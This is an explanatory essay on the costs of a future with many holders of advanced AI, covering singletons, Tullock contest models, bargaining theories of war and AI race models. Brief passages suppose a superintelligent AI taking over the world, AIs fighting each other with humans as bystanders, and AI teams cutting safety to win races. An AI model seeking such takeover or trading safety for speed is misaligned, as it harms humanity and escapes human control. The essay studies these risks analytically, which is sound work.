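# Conflict, competition and wasted resources as costs of a future with many holders of advanced AI

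## One power holder, many power holders, and what could be lost

Advanced AI could leave control over the world's resources in very few hands or in a great many. A *power holder* is a person, state, company or AI system with an independent share of that control. Many people would like a large number of power holders, because they distrust any single ruler and because people disagree about what a good future contains. But power holders can also fight, arm against each other, outgrow each other and scramble for whatever nobody owns yet. All of that uses up resources that could have gone to something good. It is unclear how large these losses are, and whether they could cancel the benefit of having power holders with many different values.

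The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a *singleton* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can stop any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. Bostrom also counts a moral code that everybody follows and enforces, if it is detailed enough to coordinate action across the whole world. A government of all the Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies existed within reach.

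In a *multipolar future*, several power holders coexist and none can impose its will on the rest. The term comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 17*, glosses it as a situation where no single agent takes over the world. (Scholars of international relations use "multipolar" more narrowly, for a system with three or more great powers.)

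A singleton need not have a single set of values. Bostrom stresses that it could contain a huge variety of agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, with the inhabitants or their representatives deciding its policy. Power holders with nearly identical values can also still race each other. How many values have a say is therefore a separate question from whether an authority can bind everybody. Much of the appeal of plurality comes from the variety of values, but most of the waste comes from the lack of such an authority. A large part of the dispute is whether a world can give many values a say and still have an authority that binds everybody.

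### Why people want many power holders, and why others fear them

The most familiar reason to prefer many power holders is insurance against a bad ruler. If a state goes bad today, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and its reformers can copy better-run societies. Bostrom, who thinks a singleton is more likely than not in the long run, grants that these protections would not work under a bad one.

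The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein illustrate the idea with numbers in *The Polarity Problem*. Suppose each new superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one such AI takes over, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If many coexist, about a tenth will almost certainly be friendly, and they may be able to protect humans in coalition with others. The expected share of power in friendly hands is 10% either way, so the argument also needs the premise that a guaranteed tenth of the power is worth more than a 10% chance of all of it. That is plausible if the aim is survival, but much less so if twice the resources is always twice as good. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add the caveat that humans may die as bystanders if the AIs fight persistently.

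Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* notes that extreme concentration of power is unfair and that many routes to it, such as coups, are illegitimate. Its models leave out both points. One of those models weighs the chance of rare, very good actors against the chance of rare destructive ones. A lone ruler surrounded by flatterers may also think poorly about what to aim for. With many power holders, those who have different values can engage in *moral trade*, an exchange that leaves each side better off by its own moral views.

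Even *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of many power holders, lists serious risks: more actors able to mount civilization-threatening attacks, constant attempts at takeover, and traps in which self-interest makes everybody worse off. Bostrom argues that the one property all singletons share is the ability to solve such global coordination problems.

### Four kinds of loss

War causes the most visible losses in a world with many power holders. When two states fight over a province, the winner is left with wrecked factories and fewer people to govern. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) also counts the spending on weapons and protection in a general war for resources, and the collaboration that the enemies passed up. At the extreme, a doomsday weapon could kill everyone.

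Arming uses up resources even if war never comes. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) gives the standard example. Two parties fear each other, and each builds a huge arsenal to counter the other's. Both would have preferred to keep small arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere.

Even without hostility, population growth lowers average income when it outpaces economic growth. Bostrom warns that this could happen once minds run on computers, because a program can copy itself almost instantly and the copy needs no childhood. He puts the potential doubling time at days or less. Take a much slower case, in which the economy doubles every year and the number of minds doubles every month. After a year there are 4,096 minds for every original one but only twice the output, so income per head has fallen to 1/2,048 of what it was. Moving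 into space would help only for a while. As a commenter on *Superintelligence 17* points out, the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, which exponential growth eventually exceeds.

This result depends a good deal on the rules of inheritance. Population grows to the resource limit if newcomers draw on a common pool, and the guide to Bostrom's book notes that parents could prevent this by providing for their offspring from their own wealth. A single authority could impose such a rule everywhere, but among independent power holders, whoever ignores it may end up with most of the population. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, describes the resulting worry that fast-copying AIs will compete so hard for resources that any value that does not help them spread disappears.

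The last loss comes from races for unclaimed resources. If two fishing companies each buy faster boats to reach the same unowned shoal first, the shoal still holds the same number of fish, so for the two companies together the extra spending is wasted. The economist Robin Hanson uses the phrase "burning the cosmic commons" for the version in space, where competitors use up unowned resources to reach further resources before their rivals.

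### Regretted waste, and resources in worse hands

Carlsmith separates two complaints about competition that people often treat as one. The first is that competition can leave every party worse off than some other arrangement available to them all. The arsenals and the fishing boats are examples. No party wants the waste, so the remedy is an agreement they can trust. Such agreements are hard to reach and harder to enforce, but Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many of these losses, and he reports a common hope that better technology will make coordination easier.

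The other complaint is that competition may favour bad values. It does not if the *strategy-stealing* assumption holds. Under this assumption, any strategy for gaining influence is equally open to holders of any values, so shares of resources persist. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness and someone who wants to fill it with paperclips can gather resources in the same way, and need differ only in what they eventually build.

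It may fail. Carlsmith's main example is *locust values*, which aim at expansion and consumption for their own sake. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. The paperclip maker would not make that trade, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips. It would gladly sign a treaty against such burning, but the locust has no reason to, because it likes burning. Milder handicaps could matter too. A party that refuses to lie, or that stops to reflect before it expands, may lose ground to one that does neither.

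Two decades earlier, Bostrom drew a related distinction between two ways of being outcompeted. Beings who care about joy, love or play could gradually lose their resources and die out. Or they could survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero. He considers the second outcome a disaster too, because of everything they could have done with the rest of that wealth.

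A shift of this kind need not destroy anything. The resources still exist and somebody is using them, so whether the shift counts as a loss depends on whose values are used to judge it. Regretted waste is a loss by the values of every party involved. Anyone who adds the two together without saying so is mixing waste that rivals could agree to avoid with a conflict that they may not be able to settle by any agreement.

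### Keeping the accounts

Expressing the value of the future as a product of factors helps to keep these considerations separate. In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) approximate the future's expected value as the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, multiplied by the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided. *Introducing Better Futures* uses illustrative values of 80% for the first factor and 10% for the second, which gives 8% of the value of the best feasible future. Removing all the risk of catastrophe would raise the total to 10%, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%.

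Rivalry can do damage in both of those factors, so a finer split suits the question of waste:

**value = S × (1 − D) × Q**

S is the chance of avoiding a conflict that leaves almost nothing of value. D is the share of all resources wasted along the way, and Q is the average value of how the remaining resources are used, on a scale where 1 is the best possible use. The risk of a devastating final war lowers S, while smaller wars, idle arsenals and races raise D. A shift towards locust values lowers Q, and so does population growth that drives everyone to subsistence, unless one believes the extra lives make up for their poverty.

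Suppose, with invented numbers, that a multipolar future has S = 0.9, D = 0.2 and Q = 0.5. Its value is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Suppose a singleton has better odds of peace (S = 0.95) and very little waste (D = 0.02), but a Q of only 0.3 because the ruler may be a bad one. Its value is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.3, or about 0.28. The multipolar future is better in this case, and would remain so until its power holders wasted about 38% of all resources. But if D stays at 0.2 and plurality raises Q only to 0.35 instead of 0.5, the multipolar future's value falls to about 0.25 and the singleton is better. Comparing the two futures therefore requires knowing how much plurality adds to Q, as well as how much it wastes.

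Economists study *contests*, in which parties spend resources they cannot recover to raise their chance or share of a prize. Those who do usually report *dissipation*, the resources used up, as a fraction of the prize. This is easy to confuse with D, which is a fraction of all resources. If rivals use up half of a prize that makes up a tenth of all resources, dissipation is 0.5 but D is only 0.05.

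The formula also treats value as proportional to the resources left over. That suits *resource-linear* values, for which twice the resources is always twice as good. For *satiable* values, which a limited amount of resources can nearly fulfil, even a large D may hardly matter. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises a different objection, that factors running from zero to one leave out futures that are worse than nothing. The objection is fair and applies to Q, which would be negative if the winners used their resources to create suffering. Waste would then make the outcome less bad.

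The factors are also not independent. An arsenal raises D, and it may raise S by deterring attack or lower S by provoking one. Competition can also affect Q. Bostrom describes how powers that expect to be outcompeted may cut back on worthwhile activities well before any rival overruns them, which makes the future less valuable even though little has been wasted. When factors are correlated, multiplying their averages can give the wrong expected value. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with no waste and Q = 0.8, the other with half of all resources wasted and Q = 0.2. Multiplying the averages gives 0.375, while the true average is 0.45.

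A single ruler has drawbacks under every heading too. Anyone who tries to create a singleton by force, against opponents with real power, risks causing the war that the singleton is meant to prevent, which lowers S. Bostrom also expects some singletons to have substantial extra bureaucracy and inefficiency, which belong under D. Under Q, if the singleton goes bad, so does the whole civilization. Carlsmith adds stagnation and homogeneity to the dangers of top-down control, though he thinks the best futures would need a good deal of constraint on competition.

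### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

No single method measures S, D and Q. Formal theory derives how much rational rivals would spend, or when they would fight, from stated assumptions, so its results are only as good as the fit between those assumptions and the real parties. Physical calculations can set an upper limit on some losses, such as the energy needed for a faster spacecraft, but they can't show whether anyone would choose to use that much. Experiments isolate causes, but usually with small stakes and short horizons. Surveys provide evidence about Q by recording what people value and how much would satisfy them, though the answers may change with reflection or wealth. Institutional cases show that some groups with different values have limited their rivalry, but under conditions that may not carry over to AI.

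History offers cases with real stakes, but few of them are independent. Carlsmith calls the past century's evidence on which political arrangements compete best "a little underpowered". Selection also biases the record. Bostrom points out that observers will always find that life on their own planet survived, however rare survival is. Similarly, a war that killed everyone would leave no one to record it, so the absence of such a war from the record is weak evidence that S is high. Models that add up the effects have all of these gaps. They are most useful for finding which guess matters most, and Forethought warns that the final numbers from its own models are very sensitive to parameters that no one can yet estimate well.

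## How much rivals spend in contest models

Economists first studied the waste from contests by looking at politics. Suppose a government will give one firm a monopoly on sugar imports, worth $100 million in extra profit. Several firms hire lobbyists and lawyers to get it. Only one firm wins, but the lobbyists and lawyers for all of them have used working hours that could have produced something useful. The extra profit is a *rent*, and competing for it is *rent-seeking*. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent seeking*, credit a 1967 article by the economist Gordon Tullock with the idea that society loses when people can compete for rents. Until then, economists had mostly counted a monopolist's profit as a transfer from its customers, which leaves society as a whole no poorer. Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, rank Tullock's point among the most original in twentieth-century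 economics.

According to *Public Goods, Rent Dissipation, and Candidate Competition*, early researchers presumed that rivals would together spend as much as the prize is worth. The reasoning is that as long as the prize exceeds the total spent on it, one more contestant can hope to profit by joining. If that were always true, rivals would spend a galaxy's worth of resources for every galaxy they claimed. In explicit models, rivals spend the full value of the prize only under certain conditions.

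### Tullock's contest

In 1980 Tullock proposed a formula that much of the later work uses. Each of n parties chooses an amount x to spend and cannot get it back. It then wins a prize worth V with probability

**p = xʳ / (sum of every party's xʳ)**

This is a *contest success function*. The exponent r, often called decisiveness, sets how reliably the bigger spender wins. With r = 1, the contest works like a raffle where each dollar buys one ticket. A party that spends twice as much as its only rival wins 59% of the time at r = 0.5, 67% at r = 1 and 80% at r = 2. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, explain that a higher r means less noise between effort and outcome. They also note that p can stand for a share of the prize instead of the chance of winning all of it, and that parties who are indifferent to risk spend the same either way.

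Tullock's formula is less arbitrary than it looks. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the derivations of such functions into four types, some from random noise and some from axioms, and the formula follows from all four. But one of the axioms, that the relative chances of two parties stay the same when a third drops out, is doubtful. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives the counterexample of a three-team sports league, where results against the third team can decide which of the other two finishes first.

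Each party wants to maximise its expected prize minus its spending, pV − x. It should therefore keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected prize. If all n parties spend the same x, a small increase by one of them raises its chance of winning at the rate r(n − 1)/(n²x). Multiplying by V and setting the result equal to 1 gives

**x = r(n − 1)V/n²**

All n parties together spend r(n − 1)V/n. At r = 1 the results are:

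| Parties | Each spends | All spend together | Each expects to gain, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25V | 0.5V | 0.25V |
| 10 | 0.09V | 0.9V | 0.01V |
| 100 | 0.0099V | 0.99V | 0.0001V |

As the number of parties n grows, each spends less, but their total spending rises towards r times the prize V, which is the whole prize when r = 1. Past about ten parties, the total depends much more on r than on n. A hundred parties at r = 0.1 together spend only about a tenth of the prize.

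The formula stops working once r exceeds n/(n − 1), because each party's expected gain, V/n minus its spending, turns negative and it would do better to spend nothing. This limit is 2 for two parties, 1.11 for ten and about 1.01 for a hundred. Above it, there is no symmetric pure-strategy equilibrium, in which every party spends the same fixed amount, so the parties have to randomise. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, showed that a symmetric equilibrium in randomised spending exists when r is above 2. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) combines this with later results to show that, at or above the limit, equal rivals together spend the full value of the prize on average.

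When r is infinite, the highest spender always wins. Economists call this an all-pay auction because the losers pay their bids too. With two equal rivals, each bids a random amount between zero and V, with every amount equally likely. Against such an opponent, a bid of x wins with probability x/V, so it brings in x on average, exactly what it cost, and no bid does better than another. Together the two rivals spend V on average, and half the time they spend more than V. A race in which the first ship to arrive takes everything is closer to this case than to a raffle.

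Waste can also reach the full prize at low r if anyone can join. In Corchón's model, people choose between the contest and ordinary work. If r = 1 and ordinary work earns each person 1% of V, ten people will enter the contest, because with ten contestants each expects to gain the same 1%. Together they spend 0.9V on the contest and give up 0.1V of ordinary output, so society loses V in all. With a lower r, each contestant spends less, but more people leave their jobs to compete, and the two losses still add up to V. Many real contests avoid this result because only a few parties have the position or the means to compete.

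Spending also depends on the order of moves. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that when contestants move one after another, a few are enough to use up almost the whole prize. For contests split into battles, *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that expected spending stays below the value of the prize whenever the contest could end after a finite number of battles. The upper limit on spending rises towards the full value of the prize as the minimum number of battles needed to end the contest grows.

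### Starting wealth as a cap

These results measure spending against the prize, and say nothing about what the rivals already own. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, included both in a toy model during an online debate about whether competitors in space would burn much of it. Two players each own half of Galaxy 1 and compete for Galaxy 2. They burn parts of their halves, a and b, and divide Galaxy 2 in proportion to the amounts burned. Player A ends up with

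**(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)**

This is Tullock's contest with two parties, r = 1 and V = 1, so each player burns 0.25, half of what it started with. Each then holds 0.25 of Galaxy 1 and half of Galaxy 2, or 0.75 in total. Together they have burned half a galaxy, which is half of the prize (dissipation = 0.5) and a quarter of all the resources in the model (D = 0.25).

Now suppose the prize is worth ten galaxies. By the formula, each player should spend 2.5 galaxies, but each owns only 0.5. Both spend everything, because even then one more unit of spending would return five. The loss is one galaxy out of eleven, or 9%. Although the players waste all they have, D falls from 25% to 9% because they run out of resources to spend. The worst prize for this pair is two galaxies, at which they lose one galaxy in three.

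Rivals cannot spend more than their combined starting wealth, and rational rivals will not on average spend more than the prize is worth. The smaller of these two amounts is at most half of their sum, so a single contest over an unclaimed prize can waste on average at most half of all resources (the rivals' wealth plus the prize), however many parties join and however decisive spending is. Che and Gale (1997) study this kind of spending limit for ordinary rent-seekers in *Rent Dissipation When Rent Seekers Are Budget Constrained*.

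Rivals might get around the cap by borrowing against the prize, if anybody would lend to them, or by spending one prize to win the next. Suppose rivals start with one galaxy, compete for ten more of the same size one after another, and spend all they have on each contest. They finish with one galaxy out of eleven. If each prize is instead ten times the size of the one before, they lose a much smaller share. After prizes of 10, 100 and 1,000 galaxies, they have spent 111 galaxies and hold 1,000, a loss of 10%. A series of contests is therefore most wasteful when the later prizes are no bigger than the earlier ones.

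Some participants in the debate thought the model exaggerated the loss, because rivals could send huge numbers of very fast probes using a tiny fraction of their resources. In the formula, their view implies that r is close to zero beyond some modest level of spending. If each extra probe instead improves a rival's chances the way another raffle ticket would, r stays near 1.

### Rivals who want different amounts, or start from different positions

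The table above assumes that everybody values the prize equally. If two parties value it at V₁ and V₂, Corchón's results for r = 1 give a total spend of

**V₁V₂ / (V₁ + V₂)**

With equal stakes, total spending is half the prize, as before. With stakes of 100 and 1, it is 0.99, which is less than the smaller stake. The party with little to gain spends almost nothing, so its opponent can spend little and still win 99% of the time. A party with satiable values could be in the weaker position once it has most of what it wants. A party whose stake is more than about 2.4 times its rival's does better by competing than by tossing a coin for the prize without spending anything.

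Spending can still be high when one party cares little about the prize. Suppose two parties value a prize at 10 and a third values it at 1. The third stays out, because at r = 1 it would join only if its stake were above 5, and the other two spend 5 between them, just as they would without it. The savings therefore come only when at most one party cares a great deal, and even among a hundred power holders, two who do are enough to keep spending high.

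Parties that share a goal may also spend less, because each hopes another will do the work. *Public Goods, Rent Dissipation, and Candidate Competition* shows that when the prize is a public good, total spending is less than the contenders' average stake. For example, if ten power holders all want a galaxy left untouched, each may leave its protection to the other nine.

A defender's advantage in position also lowers spending, because it makes extra effort less useful to both sides. Suppose the defender wins 90% of the time at equal spending, instead of half. With r = 1, each side then spends 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 of the prize, and the total is 18% of the prize instead of 50%. Such an advantage is a mild form of *defence dominance*, in which holding a territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it.

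### When rivals can seize everything

Tullock's contestants fight over one prize, and the rest of their property is safe. Losses can be much larger when it isn't. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer 1995) defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources with no regulation from above, and treats it as an order that can last. Examples in a 2009 reprint include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals.

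Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, sets out a simple model in which two countries each divide their resources between guns and butter. All the butter is pooled, and the countries' guns determine who gets it, by Tullock's formula. In equilibrium each country puts r/(1 + r) of its resources into guns, which is half of everything at r = 1. The share is so high partly because a country that makes less butter loses only the part it would have kept, while its rival loses the rest.

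Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, extends the comparison to larger groups. For n equal parties, the model implies that each spends this share of its resources on fighting:

**r(n − 1) / (1 + r(n − 1))**

At r = 1 that comes to 50% for two parties, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. These percentages match those in the table, but they are now fractions of all resources, so they are values of D. Low decisiveness also protects much less. At r = 0.1, a hundred parties spend about 10% of the prize in Tullock's contest but 91% of all resources under anarchy, where each would keep only a hundredth of whatever it produced.

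In these models, the more productive side can end up with the smaller share. Suppose both countries have the same resources, but one can make four times as much butter from them as the other. At r = 1, the more productive country makes half as many guns, because it gives up more butter for each one, and so it ends up with only a third of the output. Skaperdas compares this with the steppe peoples who conquered richer and more settled states. He adds that the result depends on the model's simple treatment of production, and that in more general versions the more productive side can also be the stronger one. But if power does tend to pass to the less productive side, shares of resources will not persist as strategy-stealing assumes.

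Anarchy may end before rivals have wasted everything. Hirshleifer finds that it is sustainable only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise it dissolves, either into a formless state he calls "amorphy" or into a more organised one, such as a hierarchy. If a small lead in arms wins nearly everything, the leader can take over the others one by one. Incomes can also fall too low as the number of contestants, n, grows. In Hausken's model, each contestant's income falls in proportion to 1/n at r = 1. The conditions that make anarchy most wasteful therefore also make it least stable, and it can end in a singleton.

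### Testing the assumptions

These losses are calculated as if everything contestants spend is destroyed, but some of it may only change hands. A bribe, for example, enriches the official by as much as it costs the firm, though people may then compete for the official's job. Other spending has useful side effects. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) reserve the term "pure conflict" for contests that do not benefit third parties, and they note that the internet and computers have roots in military research. They also ask why people who wanted such inventions would not pay for them directly. In the basic contest, letting contestants recover part of their spending does not reduce the total cost, because Corchón's formula for that cost does not include the price of effort. If effort becomes half as expensive, rivals buy twice as much of it.

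The fraction lost may also depend on the size of the prize. In Tullock's contest, where costs rise in proportion to effort, the fraction is the same whatever the prize. In *Success functions in large contests* (2024), costs rise with the square of effort, and the fraction lost grows with the prize. When the prizes are large enough, the formula puts costs above their value, but this is hard to accept as a prediction, since a party free to spend nothing would do so rather than take a loss.

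Skaperdas finds that rivals often gain by dividing the stakes without fighting, because war is destructive and its outcome is uncertain. But they still arm, and may arm more than they would for war. Suppose two sides contest a resource worth 100, war would destroy 40 of it, and r = 1. If they expect war, each spends 15 on arms and can expect to have 15 left after paying for them. If they will divide the resource according to their chances of winning a war, each spends 25 on arms to improve its bargaining position and ends with 25. Both are then better off than under war, but more heavily armed. If they instead share equally the 40 that peace saves, and let arms affect only the division of the other 60, each spends 15 and ends with 35. A norm that gives less weight to threats therefore has economic value, even if no authority enforces it.

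Parties who expect to meet again are usually expected to cooperate, for fear of losing future cooperation, but Skaperdas shows that the future can also make war attractive. In the example, two states share 100 units in each of two periods, and each must spend 20 on arms, so peace gives each state 30 per period. War in the first period gives each state an average of only 20 in that period, but the winner eliminates its rival and gets all 100 in the second period without arming. Before the war, that prospect is worth an average of 50 to each state. War is therefore the better choice for any state that values the second period more than half as much as the first. Power holders that expect to exist for millions of years would presumably value the future far more than that, so patience alone is poor grounds for expecting peace.

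Real spending can be higher or lower than these formulas predict. People in laboratory contests often spend more than the equilibrium amount. States spend much less than the two-country model implies at r = 1, which is 50% of output. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite an estimate that military spending was about 2.3% of world output in 2023. To match that figure with two countries, r would have to be about 0.02. A more likely explanation is that much of what a modern economy produces is hard to seize, and that norms and treaties hold spending down. Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote in 2006 that they knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions.

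### What makes the losses small or nearly total

For unclaimed prizes, waste depends heavily on the size of the prize compared with what the rivals own. If the prize is far larger, the cap on spending keeps D small. If it is far smaller, there is little worth fighting for. The danger comes from prizes between these extremes, and from long series of similar prizes whose value rivals can waste one after another. Within those limits, waste is highest when spending decides who wins and at least two parties badly want the prize.

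For property that somebody already holds, the share that others can take matters most. Suppose that 90% of each party's output is safe and the other 10% goes into a common pot that the parties fight over. With a hundred parties and r = 1, spending on fighting falls from 99% of all resources to about 10%. Lowering r to 0.1 while all output remains open to seizure only reduces it to 91%. Making both changes reduces it to about 1%. A world with a hundred power holders could therefore lose anywhere from almost none to almost all of its resources, and secure property makes more difference than the number of owners.

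## Why rivals fight or arm in bargaining models

Most contest models show how much rivals spend once they compete, but leave out the option of making a deal. Two states that both want a province could avoid a war by drawing the border roughly where the fighting would have left it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats their failure to do so as the central puzzle about war. Fighting kills people and destroys property whoever wins, so some division of the stakes would leave both sides better off than war would. A leader's expectation of gaining from a war therefore doesn't explain it, and neither does the lack of a world government to prevent it. An explanation has to show why the two sides could not find a deal they both preferred to war, or could not rely on one.

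### The range of deals that beat war

Suppose the disputed territory is worth 1 and the winner of a war takes all of it. State A wins with probability p, and war costs the two states c_A and c_B. War is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If peace gives A a share x and B the rest, both prefer peace whenever

**p − c_A < x < p + c_B**

The *bargaining range* is the set of deals that both sides prefer to war. Suppose the prize is worth 1, A's chance of winning is 0.6, and war costs each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both sides prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. The range is 0.2 wide, which is the combined cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. Fearon measures the costs relative to the value of the prize, so the same losses leave less room when the prize is larger.

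The result assumes that neither side enjoys fighting for its own sake or likes to gamble. The range of deals that both sides prefer to war is wider if one side has satiable values and would be content with half, because that side has a strong reason to avoid an all-or-nothing war. The range is narrower if one side sees little value in anything short of total victory.

### Bluffing

Deals can fail because each side knows things about itself that the other does not. Suppose A, one of the same two states, cannot tell whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.35, and thinks both equally likely. If A demands 0.7, B will accept in either case. If A demands 0.95, B will accept only if its costs are high, and otherwise there is war, which is worth 0.5 to A. The larger demand brings A 0.725 on average, which is more than 0.7, so A makes it and accepts a 50% chance of war.

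A could ask B about its costs of war, but B would claim they were low even if they were high, because that claim brings a better offer. Fearon shows that words alone therefore change nothing. B can make its claim credible by doing something that a state with high costs would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but such a signal is often credible only because it creates a risk of war.

His example of a dispute about strength is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses but could not share it without endangering its plan of attack, and the Russians would have dismissed a claim without evidence as a boast. Russia refused to compromise because its leaders believed Japan would not dare to fight.

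Bluffing is a weaker explanation for long wars, because after a few years of fighting each side knows the other's strength and resolve fairly well. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that learning more about an opponent can make war more likely. Britain made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure how much he wanted, and stopped once it became convinced he wanted more than it would ever grant.

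### Promises that nobody can enforce

Rivals who know everything about each other can still fight if one of them would later have reason to break a deal. Fearon compares the risk of surprise attack to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. In the formal version, no peaceful split is safe if attacking first, instead of being attacked, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the combined costs of war. With costs of 0.1 each, an advantage of more than 20 percentage points is enough. When defence has the advantage, the range of safe deals widens.

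However, offensive weapons do not always make peace harder. If they make both total victory and total defeat more likely, a state that cares mainly about survival has more to fear from war. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) uses a two-state model to argue that a greater offensive advantage leads to better outcomes under some conditions.

Preventive war comes from a shift in power over time. Suppose war permanently destroys a share d of all resources, and a rising state's chance of winning will increase from p to p + Δ in the next round. If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) of the resources from then on. If it waits, the rising state can demand as much as a war would then bring it, which leaves the declining state with 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). For very patient states, whatever happens in the single round before the shift hardly matters.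 Powell shows that the declining state then prefers war whenever

**Δ(1 − d) > d**

Suppose the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 30% to 70%, and war would destroy a fifth of everything. The declining state can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the original resources if it fights now, but only 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44% if it waits. The rising state would promise it 56% forever to avoid the war, but both sides know that the rising state can demand new terms once it is stronger. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, and need not fear an attack.

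If war would destroy a fifth of everything (d = 0.2), any shift of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. At d = 0.05, about 5 points are enough. If war would destroy half of everything or more, no shift is large enough, because Δ cannot exceed 1. The more a war would destroy, the larger the shift needed to cause it, so cheap and precise weapons make war more likely in this model.

A slower shift gives the rising state time to compensate the declining one. Suppose half of the value at stake comes before the shift. If the rising state hands over everything until then, waiting is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 72% to the declining state, so peace is better for it than fighting. For power holders that expect to last millions of years, any period before a shift would be a tiny part of what is at stake, so this would help little. The rising state can also give up some of the sources of its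 new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that had gained territory made transfers to the others, as an example of this.

Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that the theory predicts rising states will keep the peace because they grow stronger by waiting, yet Germany and Japan were rising states when they went to war in the Second World War. Leventoğlu and Slantchev, in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory does not explain how fighting would solve the problem of trust that caused the war.

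### Stakes that cannot be divided

Some stakes seem impossible to share. In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over which prince would become king of Spain. Fearon accepts indivisible stakes as a third possible cause of war but doubts they matter much, because rivals can usually trade money or other concessions, take turns, or draw lots. He mentions that Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

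Powell argues that indivisibility is another problem of trust. If A would win a war with a chance of 0.6, the two sides can hold a lottery for the prize with the same odds. The lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 for war. Both should prefer the lottery, but the loser may refuse to hand over the prize. An authority that could enforce the result would remove the problem, even though the prize would still be indivisible.

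### When peace costs more than war

The bargaining models so far assume that keeping the peace uses no resources, but Skaperdas's two-period example showed earlier that war can leave a side better off if the winner no longer has to arm. If weapons use up 15% of all resources for as long as the rivalry lasts, and a war at even odds would permanently destroy 10%, each side can expect 45% of the original resources from war and 42.5% from peace. Powell finds that for very patient states, at least one side prefers war whenever it would destroy a smaller share of resources than the two sides together use for deterrence.

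He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower considered this choice. Eisenhower feared that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". With only two power holders, such a war would also end the plurality, since the winner would become a singleton. A permanently high D can therefore be a reason to risk everything in a single war.

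Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) describes a feedback loop. When a state arms to deter its rival, it has less left to enjoy in peace, so war becomes relatively more attractive to it. The rival must then arm more to deter it. Coe and Dalton's *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War* (2023) estimates that arming cost humanity at least three times as much as war did from 1960 to 2008.

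### Races to build advanced AI

Rivals racing to build powerful AI can do harm without attacking each other if they neglect safety to finish first. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) give each team a skill level and let it choose a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids a disaster that would leave every team with nothing. Enmity measures how much a team loses when a rival builds a safe AI first, from 0 if the team does not mind who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

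When every team knows the others' skill, the highest safety level the leading team can maintain is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it took more care, the runner-up would gain by taking less care and overtaking it. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

The table shows the chance of disaster in the model when enmity is 1 and skill is spread evenly between 0 and 4. This range makes skill matter much more than risk-taking.

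| Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everybody knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 20% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 65% |

More teams raise the risk in both columns, because the gap between the best two is usually smaller and a team that doesn't know its own skill is less likely to win unless it takes risks. Knowing each other's skill raises the risk because close rivals discover that they are close. If skill varies only between 0 and 1, two teams with this knowledge already face a 67% chance of disaster.

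These percentages are not forecasts. The model has one winner and one decision, and its scale for safety is arbitrary. Later models change some of these features:

- *Information Hazards in AI Races* shows that information about rivals has two opposing effects. Teams that find they are far apart compete less, and teams that find they are close take more risks. Whether openness is dangerous then depends on how close the race is. The same work finds that races in which a small lead is more likely to decide the winner are at least as dangerous under most assumptions.
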